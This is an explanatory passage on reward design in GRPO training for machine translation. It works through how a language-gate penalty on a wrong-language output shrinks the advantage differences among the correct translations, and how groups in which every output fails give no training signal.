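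Gates can cause another problem in GRPO, because one very low score can shrink the differences between the other outputs' advantages. Suppose seven translations of a sentence get rewards of 10, 11, 11, 12, 13, 13 and 14 under WALAR's formula. On their own, the best would have an advantage of 1.53 and the worst −1.53. If an eighth translation is in the wrong language and gets −25, the standard deviation rises from 1.3 to 12.3. The best then has an advantage of 0.54 and the worst of the seven has 0.21. The policy still gets a clear signal to avoid the wrong language, but a much weaker one about which of the correct-language translations is best. A penalty only slightly below the lowest ordinary score would preserve more of the second signal. The problem shrinks as wrong-language outputs become rare.

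If all eight outputs fail a gate, they tie and the group provides no training signal. This is most likely in the languages where the policy needs the most help. If each output has a 90% chance of failing, independently of the others, all eight will fail in 43% of groups, compared with 0.4% if the chance is 50%. The Carnegie Mellon team trained only on language directions where the untrained policy had an spBLEU score between 1 and 20, which excluded those it could barely translate. Training on every direction gave slightly lower scores, 17.75 instead of 18.11 on spBLEU.
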